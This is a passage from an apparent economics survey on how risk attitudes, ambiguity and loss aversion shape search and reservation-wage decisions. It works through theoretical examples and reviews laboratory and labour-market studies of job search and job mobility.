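Kohn and Shavell prove in Theorem 13 that the threshold falls as the discount rate rises. At the threshold, the early costs of searching equal the later gains. The rest of the plan, from any later date, cannot have a negative expected value, because if it did, the searcher would do better to stop sooner. A higher discount rate shrinks the value of these later parts more than the early costs, so the expected value of searching becomes negative and she stops.

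In the wage example, a risk-neutral worker's threshold is 80 at a discount rate of 5% and 73.9 at 10%. As the rate rises without limit, the threshold falls towards 40, her income during one period of search. *Discretionary Extensions to Unemployment-Insurance Compensation and Some Potential Costs* (2023) studies a risk-neutral worker whose benefits eventually run out. She has a different reservation wage for each number of benefit payments remaining, and greater patience raises all of them.

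A risk-neutral worker who discounts at 6.1% has the same threshold, 78.4, as a worker with square-root utility who discounts at 5%. We cannot distinguish them by their choices between offers in this market, but we can by other choices. The next table gives three choices between a permanent wage of 80 and an alternative. A risk-neutral worker with a 5% discount rate is indifferent in each case.

| Worker | 40 for one period, then 82 | 100 for one period, then 79 | Coin flip for a permanent 70 or 90 |
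|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient (6.1%) | Keeps 80 | Takes alternative | Indifferent |
| Dislikes uneven income | Keeps 80 | Keeps 80 | Indifferent |
| Dislikes risk | Indifferent | Indifferent | Keeps 80 |
| Square-root expected utility | Keeps 80 | Keeps 80 | Keeps 80 |

An impatient worker takes the 100 because she wants money early, while a worker who dislikes uneven income refuses it because her income would drop afterwards. Only the coin flip involves risk. An experimenter can remove most of the effect of impatience and smoothing by running the whole search in one sitting and paying everyone at the end.

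### Unknown probabilities

So far the worker has either known the distribution of offers or had definite probabilities for what it might be, but often she has neither. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* distinguishes risk aversion, the dislike of gambles with known probabilities, from uncertainty aversion, the dislike of not knowing the probabilities. Economists also call the latter ambiguity aversion, and they call the unknown probabilities ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

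In *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (2001), a working paper that preceded the journal article *Search and Knightian uncertainty* (2004), Nishimura and Ozaki showed that risk and ambiguity have opposite effects on search. A mean-preserving spread of the wage distribution raises the reservation wage, while a loss of confidence in the distribution lowers it. The first result assumes linear utility, but a spread can lower the reservation wage of a risk-averse searcher.

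Suppose a risk-neutral worker trusts that nine offers in ten come from the uniform distribution between 0 and 100, but has no idea how the tenth is determined. If she judges each plan by its worst case, she assumes the tenth offer is worthless, and her threshold falls from 80 to 79.1. If she instead learns that the tenth offer is equally likely to be 0 or 100, which is a mean-preserving spread of the original distribution, her threshold rises to 83.0. She can refuse bad offers in both cases, but the known spread also gives her a higher chance of an excellent offer, whereas in the worst case she expects only more worthless ones.

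Kishishita, Nishimura and Ozaki (2023), in *Search and Knightian Uncertainty Revisited*, allow the worker to be partly optimistic. She gives weight α to the best case and 1 − α to the worst. If she distrusts a fraction ε of the offers, her threshold in the example satisfies

s = 40 + 20·[(1 − ε)(100 − s)²/200 + αε(100 − s)].

With α = 0.5, she behaves as if the unknown offers were a coin flip between 0 and 100. More ambiguity lowers her threshold only if α is below 0.1. This cutoff falls to 0.05 if her discount rate is 1% instead of 5%, because an excellent job benefits her for many periods and she cares more about the later ones. Kishishita and colleagues prove that, for any positive α below 1, ambiguity lengthens the search if the worker is patient enough. Nishimura and Ozaki's result therefore requires her to be almost completely pessimistic, at least in this family of preferences.

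Risk-sensitive preferences also have an interpretation in terms of ambiguity. For negative θ,

(1/θ)·ln E_p[exp(θv)] = min over q of {E_q[v] + D(q‖p)/|θ|},

where p is the distribution she has in mind, q is any alternative, and D(q‖p) measures how far q departs from p. The left side describes someone who trusts p and dislikes risk. The right side describes someone who doesn't mind risk but fears that p is wrong, and who takes an alternative less seriously the further it is from p. The two people choose the same thresholds. An observer could try to distinguish them by giving them convincing evidence that p is correct, which should raise only the second person's threshold.

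### Learning when the odds are unknown

Ambiguity reduces the lowest wage a job seeker will accept, because accepting a job gives her a known wage. Its effect is more complicated when stopping means acting on an uncertain belief. In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024) study a decision-maker who must choose between two irreversible actions and can pay to look for proof that one of them is right.

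For example, suppose a manager must launch or abandon a drug. The right decision is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. Testing costs 10 per month and yields proof at a rate of one per month if the drug works, but never if it doesn't. A manager who assigns a single probability to the drug working keeps testing while that probability is between 10% and about 84%. If she starts at 35%, she abandons the drug after 1.6 months without proof.

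An ambiguity-averse manager considers a range of probabilities that the drug works, updates each one by Bayes' rule, and judges every choice by the probability that is worst for that choice. If her range starts at 25% to 45%, she tests for 2.0 months. Abandoning the drug is worst if it works, so she judges that choice by the highest probability in her range and continues testing until that probability has fallen to 10%.

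A wider range can also make her stop too soon. At the beginning, her main fear is that the drug doesn't work and the tests are a waste of money, so she uses the lowest probability in her range. She also foresees that she will later test for too long. She may therefore stop at a random time, as a hedge between testing for too long and abandoning a good drug. If the range is 25% to 60%, Auster and colleagues' equations imply that she may stop between about 0.1 and 0.5 months, with a chance of about 8% if no proof arrives. Any one probability in her range would justify at least 1.1 months of testing. If she gets past 0.5 months, she continues for up to 2.6 months.

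This pattern depends on how the decision-maker deals with conflicts between her present and future selves. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) assumes preferences that rule out such conflicts. In its model, more ambiguity leads to more sampling until ambiguity reaches a certain level, beyond which she doesn't sample at all. In both models, greater ambiguity can increase or decrease exploration, but for different reasons.

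### Priority rules beyond expected utility

Chen and Urgun's condition for priority rules also holds in some models outside expected utility, so Weitzman's rule and the index rule for bandits survive there. Let ρ be the function that turns the possible future values of a project into a single number. For a box with opening cost c, the reservation value π then satisfies, without discounting,

π = −c + ρ(max(π, prize)).

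If ρ is the average, the equation is Weitzman's. If ρ is the lowest average over a set of probabilities, the equation describes an ambiguity-averse searcher. If ρ weights outcomes by their rank, the searcher can give extra weight to the best or worst outcomes.

In Weitzman's example, omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, so its reservation value is 140. The other technology, alpha, has a reservation value of 70. If the firm knows only that omega's probability of success is between 0.1 and 0.3, and assumes the worst case, omega's reservation value falls to 240 − 20/0.1 = 40 and the firm starts with alpha instead. If the firm knows that the probability is 0.2 but weights success at 0.3, omega's reservation value rises to 173. Chen and Urgun compare this overweighting to a fear of missing out, because the searcher dwells on the good outcome she might miss by not trying a project.

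These rules require the searcher to assess the uncertainty about each project separately. If the worst case for one project depends on what happens with another, the projects can't be valued independently. For example, a firm that fears that a single hidden cause could ruin two technologies can't safely rank them one at a time.

### Losses and reference points

A loss-averse person compares outcomes with a reference point and gives losses more weight than equal gains, for example twice as much. The effect on her search depends on the reference point and on whether she considers costs and prizes together.

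In the earlier search with prizes between 0 and 100 and a cost of 2 per draw, loss aversion hardly matters if the searcher compares her final net payoff with never having searched, because she almost always comes out ahead. If she feels each fee as a separate loss, a fee of 2 hurts her as much as losing 4 would hurt a risk-neutral person, and her threshold falls from 80 to 71.7. If she compares the result of each draw, after its cost, with the offer she already holds, her threshold is 73.6.

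These effects are large compared with those of ordinary risk aversion. A CARA searcher who values a coin flip between 100 and nothing at 38 has a threshold of 79.4. Her utility function is almost straight over stakes as small as 2, but a loss-averse searcher's function has a kink at the reference point, which makes him mind small losses too. If we divide the prizes and the search cost by 100, the CARA searcher becomes practically risk neutral, while the loss-averse searcher's threshold remains the same fraction of the highest prize. Testing at several stakes can therefore help to distinguish risk aversion from loss aversion, but it would not distinguish loss aversion from a dislike of searching that also grew with the stakes.

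Money already spent can also affect whether a searcher continues. Suppose she expected to net 80, the average result of the best risk-neutral plan, and keeps this figure as her reference point. After five draws she has spent 10 and her best offer is 80, so stopping leaves her 10 short. If each unit of loss counts twice as much as each unit of gain, she stops. Her utility is still a concave function of final wealth, despite the kink at the reference point, so Bäuerle and Rieder's theorem applies: she never searches longer than a risk-neutral person, and loss aversion alone does not make her chase her losses.

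In prospect theory, the psychological model that loss aversion comes from, each further unit of loss also hurts less than the one before. For example, let a gain of x be worth √x and a loss of x be worth −2√x. Another fee now increases her shortfall from 10 to 12, which hurts much less than going from 0 to 2, and a good draw could eliminate the shortfall. She therefore draws again with 80 in hand, and would do so with any offer up to about 84. If she had been offered 80 after only one draw, she would have been 2 short and, by the same comparison looking one draw ahead, would have stopped.

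Past spending never raises the acceptance threshold of a risk-neutral, CARA or DARA searcher who knows the distribution and faces a constant search cost. A searcher who becomes choosier as her costs mount may therefore be trying to avoid accepting a loss. Or she may have learned that the market is better than she thought, so a test for loss aversion would have to hold her beliefs fixed.

Reference points can also make her plans inconsistent. She may intend to stop after five draws, but by then her shortfall from the reference point may have changed her attitude to the next gamble. Auster and colleagues cite several studies of such stopping under prospect theory, including work by Barberis and by Ebert and Strack. A searcher who foresees the problem might set a limit in advance or decide not to begin.

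### Risk-seeking searchers

If utility is convex, the basic result reverses. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so every inequality in Kohn and Shavell's proof changes direction. If person B's utility is a strictly convex transformation of person A's, B rejects every offer that A rejects and some that A accepts.

In the risk-sensitive model, a positive θ raises the value of waiting and therefore the reservation wage. With exponential utility over final wealth and a cost of 2 per draw, a searcher who would pay 62 for a coin flip that pays 100 or nothing has a threshold of 80.6. One who would pay 86.3 has a threshold of 82.5. Even a strong taste for risk adds little to the search here, because the most she can gain from another draw at these thresholds is less than 20.

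## What do experiments and labour-market data show?

People in search experiments usually stop sooner than a risk-neutral searcher would, and unemployed people who dislike risk report lower reservation wages. Both findings fit the theory. But measured risk aversion has not predicted how long people search in the laboratory, and it is not reliably associated with shorter unemployment. The effect is hard to detect partly because, in many searches, ordinary risk aversion should only slightly lower the threshold for accepting an offer.

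### Job search in the laboratory

Cox and Oaxaca ran two sets of job-search experiments, published in 1989 and 1992. In the second, 30 students at the University of Arizona each completed 16 searches of up to 20 periods. In each period a student might receive a wage offer, equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Students who accepted an offer earned that wage in every remaining period. They could not return to an offer they had rejected.

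The deadline makes the reservation wage fall over time. Suppose, for simplicity, that an offer arrives in every period. With two periods left, waiting is worth 5.5 on average, so a risk-neutral student accepts any wage above 2.75. With five left, the reservation wage is 5.05. For a student with square-root utility over total income, it is 2.52 with two periods left and 4.86 with five.

These thresholds are so close that the two students would behave identically in the last four periods. With five periods left, they would choose differently only if offered exactly 5. An experimenter who records only stopping times therefore learns little about people's attitudes to risk.

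In the first eight searches of Cox and Oaxaca's experiment, students chose only whether to stop or continue. In the last eight, each student also had to state a threshold, writing down a minimum wage before learning the period's outcome. An offer at or above this minimum ended the search, and the student could not accept a lower one. Students earned $21.44 on average for about an hour's work, or 96% of what the best risk-neutral strategy would have earned from the same draws.

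In this model, a risk-averse student's reservation wage is never higher than a risk-neutral student's. The table shows how well three models fit the stopping decisions in both sets of experiments.

| Model | Share of 1,080 searches that fit |
|---|---|
| Risk averse or risk neutral | 93.9% |
| Risk neutral | 76.1% |
| Hold out for 6 until the last period, then take anything | 74.8% |

The crude rule of holding out for 6 predicts stopping decisions almost as well as the risk-neutral model does, which confirms that these decisions are a weak test. The minimum wages that students wrote down are more informative. Cox and Oaxaca compared the average written minimums with each model's predictions in four versions of the task, including one that paid students 5 cents for each period of search and one that made offers rarer. They rejected the risk-neutral model and the crude rule in all four.

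The tests did not reject the model that allows risk aversion when they excluded periods in which only one student was still searching. When they included those periods, they rejected the model in the first version of the task, because one student held out for more than the risk-neutral wage. Writing down a minimum acceptable wage also seemed to change how long students searched at first, but this effect wore off.

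Students therefore asked for less than a risk-neutral person would, but the experiment does not establish why. The successful model only sets an upper limit on the reservation wage, so it would also fit a student who took the first offer out of boredom. Cox and Oaxaca note that 68% of the students in an earlier auction experiment at the same university made significantly risk-averse bids, but they did not measure the risk aversion of the 30 students who searched.

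Impatience for money is an unlikely explanation, since each session lasted only an hour. The small stakes also count against risk aversion, because each search earned about $1.30, and someone with an ordinary concave utility function over wealth would be almost exactly risk neutral about such a sum. Loss aversion, however, can matter even at these stakes.

### Measuring risk aversion and search in the same people

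Schunk and Winter (2005), in *The Relationship Between Risk Attitudes and Heuristics in Search Tasks*, tested both explanations with 68 students at the University of Mannheim. They excluded four students who apparently did not take the lottery questions seriously, leaving 64 for analysis.

In the search task, a student bought an object worth €500 to her and paid €1 for each price she drew. Prices followed a bell curve with a mean of €500 and a standard deviation of €10, and she could go back and buy at any earlier price. A risk-neutral buyer does best by buying at €490 or less, which takes 5.85 draws on average. A more risk-averse buyer should accept a higher price and make fewer draws. Each student practised as much as she liked, then completed 10 or 11 searches, one of which counted for payment.

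A separate series of 64 lottery choices measured each student's utility function. The first few choices found a sum x_1 that made her indifferent between two gambles:

- a two-in-three chance of €200, and otherwise €100
- a two-in-three chance of x_1, and otherwise nothing.

Schunk and Winter then replaced the €200 with x_1 to find a new sum, x_2, and so on up to x_6. Each step from one sum to the next adds the same amount of utility, so if the steps grow wider, the student's utility is concave. They fitted one exponential utility function to each student's gains and another to her losses, then measured loss aversion by comparing the slopes of the two functions at zero.

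By this measure, 63% of the students were risk averse about gains. In the search task, 55% bought at prices above €490 and 42% held out for a lower price. The average search took 5.07 draws. The table gives rank correlations between the lottery measures and search, with p-values in brackets.

| Measure from the lotteries | Reservation price | Draws per search |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion about gains | −0.07 (0.56) | 0.09 (0.47) |
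| Risk aversion about losses | −0.05 (0.71) | 0.14 (0.27) |
| Loss aversion | 0.28 (0.02) | −0.32 (0.01) |

Students who were more loss-averse accepted higher prices and searched less. Risk aversion had no detectable relationship with either behaviour, and risk-averse students even had slightly lower reservation prices on average than risk-seeking ones.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence against expected utility theory than it may seem. If the fitted utility functions are right, the theory predicts almost no difference in search between more and less risk-averse students. The median student had an absolute risk aversion of 0.0002 per euro. A student with this risk aversion would accept about €2,150 instead of a coin flip that pays €6,000 or nothing, but in the search task it should raise her reservation price by only about half a cent. To raise it by one euro, she would have to be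 more than 200 times as risk averse.

Schunk and Winter used large sums in the lotteries because large sums make the curvature of utility easier to measure. They assumed only that the students who were most risk averse at high stakes would also be the most risk averse at low stakes. Even if this is true, a sample of 64 is too small to reliably detect a correlation much below 0.25.

The loss aversion result has weaknesses too. No student chose between lotteries that mixed gains and losses. The smallest gain and loss in the main sequences were €200, so the slopes at zero come from extending the fitted curves well beyond the data. Schunk and Winter acknowledge this uncertainty, and report that a companion experiment by Schunk, which used mixed lotteries, gave similar results. They also report that people who avoid gambling tend to stop searching sooner. But if they scored the gambling questionnaire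 as they describe, the signs of their correlations imply the opposite.

The students' search rules provide some further evidence that reference points matter. Schunk and Winter compared each student's choices with 116 possible rules. Under one family of rules, a student stops once her payoff after costs reaches a fixed target. She therefore demands a price one euro lower after every draw, becoming choosier as her costs mount. A target rule fitted 10 of the 64 students better than any other kind of rule, and tied for the best fit for another 14. A wish to avoid a loss could produce this pattern, but risk aversion with CARA or DARA utility could not.

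### What unemployed people say they would accept

Job seekers have far more at stake than students in an experiment, so ordinary risk aversion should matter more to them. In *Risk Aversion and Reservation Wages*, Pannenberg (2007) used data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey in which people report their own willingness to take risks. More risk-averse job seekers reported significantly lower reservation wages.

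Telos' *Unemployed*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that between 60% and 90% of unemployed job seekers in the 2004 survey were risk averse, depending on the question. Other things being equal, someone completely unwilling to take risks had a reservation wage 30% lower than someone completely willing. If the proportional effect is the same across the survey's 11-point scale, each step towards unwillingness lowers the reservation wage by about 3.5%.

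A 30% difference is large but not implausible. In the earlier example of a worker who receives 40 per period while searching and cannot save, the risk-neutral reservation wage is 80. A 30% fall, to 56, would require a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 7, which is within the range Smith and Ulu consider typical. Much of that fall would come from the worker's dislike of living on 40 while she searches, rather than from risk.

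However, people do not have to act on the reservation wage they give in a survey. They can turn down a job that pays more or take one that pays less, an objection Cox and Oaxaca raised to an American survey that asked unemployed people for the lowest wage they would accept. Personality could also affect both the wage people name and how they describe their attitude to risk. Someone who describes herself as a risk-taker may be more optimistic about her prospects, and would then name a higher wage even if she were no less risk-averse.

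Savings are another possible explanation, because under DARA they affect both risk aversion and the reservation wage. Two workers with the same utility function but different savings could produce the correlation that Pannenberg found. The correlation would still reflect risk aversion, but giving the poorer worker cash could remove the difference between them.

*Risk attitudes and reservation wages of unemployed workers* (Pannenberg, 2010) addressed some of these problems with German data from 2004 to 2006. The method follows the same person over time, which removes fixed differences between people, as *The link between career risk aversion and unemployment duration* (Oberschachtsiek and Ullrich, 2010) explains. Reservation wages were again lower when risk aversion was higher. Stable traits, such as a generally optimistic personality, are therefore a less likely explanation. Savings could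 still explain the result, because an unemployed person's savings change over time.

Pannenberg also found that risk-averse job seekers adjust their reservation wages much less when unemployment benefits change. The simple model does not predict this. In the same example, raising income during unemployment from 40 to 60 increases the reservation wage by 5.5% for a risk-neutral worker and by 6.8% for one with square-root utility. Pannenberg suggests that risk-averse job seekers set their reservation wages so low that they accept almost any offer. Telos adds that this may help explain why temporary benefit cuts have had so little effect on unemployed Germans.

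### Unemployment among people who dislike risk

If risk-averse people accept lower wages, they should spend less time unemployed. An early study by Feinberg (1977) found that they did. But Feinberg inferred risk aversion from habits such as wearing seat belts, insuring cars and smoking, which may also reflect income or social class.

*The Relationship between Unemployment and Risk-Aversion* (Diaz-Serrano and O'Neill, 2004) used a more direct measure and found the opposite. In 1995 and 2000, the Bank of Italy's household survey asked heads of household how much they would pay for a security with an equal chance of gaining 10 million lire (about €5,165) or losing everything they had paid. Those who offered less were more likely to be unemployed. The estimates imply that if a risk-neutral person had a 5% chance of being unemployed, someone in the most risk-averse group would have a 6.7% chance.

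This result is fragile. It is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.059), and nearly half of those who answered said they would pay nothing. Diaz-Serrano and O'Neill counted these people as the most risk averse. But anyone who prefers more money to less should pay at least a little for an even chance of 10 million lire, so many of those who answered zero may have misunderstood the question or disliked it. Without them, the estimate is somewhat smaller and its p-value rises to about 0.17.

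The measure seems to capture real differences in risk aversion, since people who offered less were also less likely to be self-employed or to hold risky investments. But unemployment may itself have made people more cautious. Losing a job reduces income, and in the Italian data people with lower household incomes were more risk averse. Diaz-Serrano and O'Neill did not adjust for income when they estimated the chance of unemployment. Evidence from Germany also suggests that workers who lost their jobs when a plant or company closed became less willing to take risks.

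Diaz-Serrano and O'Neill offer two explanations that do not depend on reverse causation. Risk-averse people may search less intensively and so receive fewer offers. Or less risk-averse people may find better matches by searching longer, and then keep their jobs longer. In a revised version, *An Empirical Note on the Relationship between Unemployment and Risk-Aversion*, they use a model in which the long-run chance of being unemployed is

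δ/(δ + λ),

where δ is the rate at which workers lose their jobs and λ is the rate at which unemployed people receive offers. If δ is 1% per month and λ is 10%, the chance is 9.1%. If risk-averse people search less and receive offers at a rate of only 8%, it rises to 11.1%.

Even a small reduction in search effort could hide the effect of a lower reservation wage. In the example with an income of 40, a worker with logarithmic utility has a reservation wage of 76.6, compared with 80 for a risk-neutral worker, so she accepts 23.4% of offers instead of 20%. If she receives 15% fewer offers, both take about equally long to find a job. The Italian survey records neither offers nor how long people had been unemployed, so it cannot separate the effect of a lower reservation wage from that of less search or more frequent job loss.

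Oberschachtsiek and Ullrich dealt with reverse causation by measuring risk attitudes before people lost their jobs. They took people in the German panel who had worked throughout 2004 and rated their willingness to take career risks, and followed those who became unemployed between 2005 and 2007. Their sample contains 543 periods of unemployment, 472 with complete information.

In one study, risk aversion had no significant linear relationship with how long people stayed unemployed. When the analysis allowed for a curve, people with moderate attitudes to risk left unemployment sooner than those at either extreme. The effect of risk aversion also rose and fell over the first three years of unemployment.

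These more complicated patterns are hard to rely on because Oberschachtsiek and Ullrich looked for them after finding no simple relationship, and tried several curves on a fairly small sample. The study also includes only people who lost their jobs. Risk-averse people tend to choose more secure work, so those who become unemployed anyway may not be typical of risk-averse people. Still, the study does not support the simple prediction that more risk-averse people find work faster.

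### When the new job is the gamble

Employed people face a different choice, because they already know the job they would keep. A new job may turn out badly, so a risk-averse worker should demand more from an offer before she accepts it. van Huizen and Alessie (2019), in *Risk aversion and job mobility*, express this as a rule: accept an offer if

E[y | signal] ≥ y_0 + Π,

where y_0 is the value of the current job, y is the uncertain value of the new one, and Π is the premium the worker requires for taking the risk. For example, suppose the current job is worth 50 and the value of the new one has a standard deviation of 20. With CARA utility, a = 0.01 and a normal distribution, the new job has to be worth at least 52 on average. If she knew exactly what the new job was like, the premium would be zero.

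Van Huizen and Alessie tested this on 713 employees in a Dutch household panel. In December 2009, the participants had made five choices between a sure sum, ranging from €20 to €40, and a coin flip for €5 or €65. Some had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for one of their choices, while the others' choices were hypothetical. A risk-neutral person would take €40, refuse €30 and be indifferent at €35, the coin flip's average payoff. Men took the sure sum 2.9 times on average and women 3.5 times.

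Between 2010 and 2011, 6.7% of the employees changed employers. Each additional safe choice lowered the chance of a job change by 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.5). The effect was 2.1 points among participants who could win money and 0.8 points among the others. The smaller effect was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the groups. Survey questions about willingness to take risks gave similar results for the whole sample and for men, but not for women.

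Measuring risk aversion before the job changes makes reverse causation less likely. But the sample includes only about 48 job changes, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate.

By the lottery measure, more risk-averse workers sent more job applications but changed jobs less often. This suggests that they were choosier about accepting offers, but van Huizen and Alessie could only infer this because the panel records applications and not offers. They think these workers may search partly to find out what other jobs are like, which would make a move less risky. Fear of unemployment may also explain the extra applications, because the pattern disappeared when van Huizen and Alessie excluded people who were out of work by 2011.

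In the survey questions, however, people who described themselves as unwilling to take risks sent fewer applications and used fewer ways of looking for work. The correlations between the lottery measure and the survey answers were only 0.13 to 0.19, so the two measure partly different things. Whether risk aversion reduces job changes through less search or more rejected offers therefore depends on which measure is better.

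Two other predictions received limited support. Risk aversion should matter more for people with permanent contracts, who have more security to lose, but its effect did not differ significantly between permanent and temporary workers. If risk-averse workers are choosier, those who move should also gain more in pay or job satisfaction. Van Huizen and Alessie found no such difference, though they had too few job changes for a good test.

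*Short n' Steep* (Kades 2024), a preliminary draft, covers many more job changes, about 34,000 among young Americans in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. More risk-tolerant workers again changed jobs more often, but only very slightly. The yearly chance of a job change was about 1.4 percentage points higher at the top of an 11-point scale of risk tolerance than at the bottom, compared with an average of 28%. In the Dutch study, a one-standard-deviation difference in risk aversion changed the chance by 2.2 points, compared with an average of only 6.7%.

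Kades also measured how much the skills required by each new job differed from those the worker already had. More risk-tolerant workers made larger moves, though again the difference was small. Larger moves had more varied results, leading to much better-paid occupations in some cases and much worse-paid ones in others. Risk tolerance did not predict whether a worker moved to a job that required more skill or less.

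Kades explains this with a model in which workers choose how far from their current occupation to search, without knowing whether a distant job will be better or worse, and must take whatever job they draw. Workers who tolerate more risk search further away. If workers could inspect a job and refuse it, distant occupations could appeal even to the risk-averse, for the same reason that a searcher with recall can prefer widely spread offers. The prediction therefore depends on how much workers can learn about a job before they accept it.

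Reverse causation is a greater concern in the American data than in the Dutch. The American survey asked about risk tolerance only once, in 2010 or 2011, and about 63% of the job changes had happened before 2010. Earlier moves that went well may have made workers more willing to take risks.
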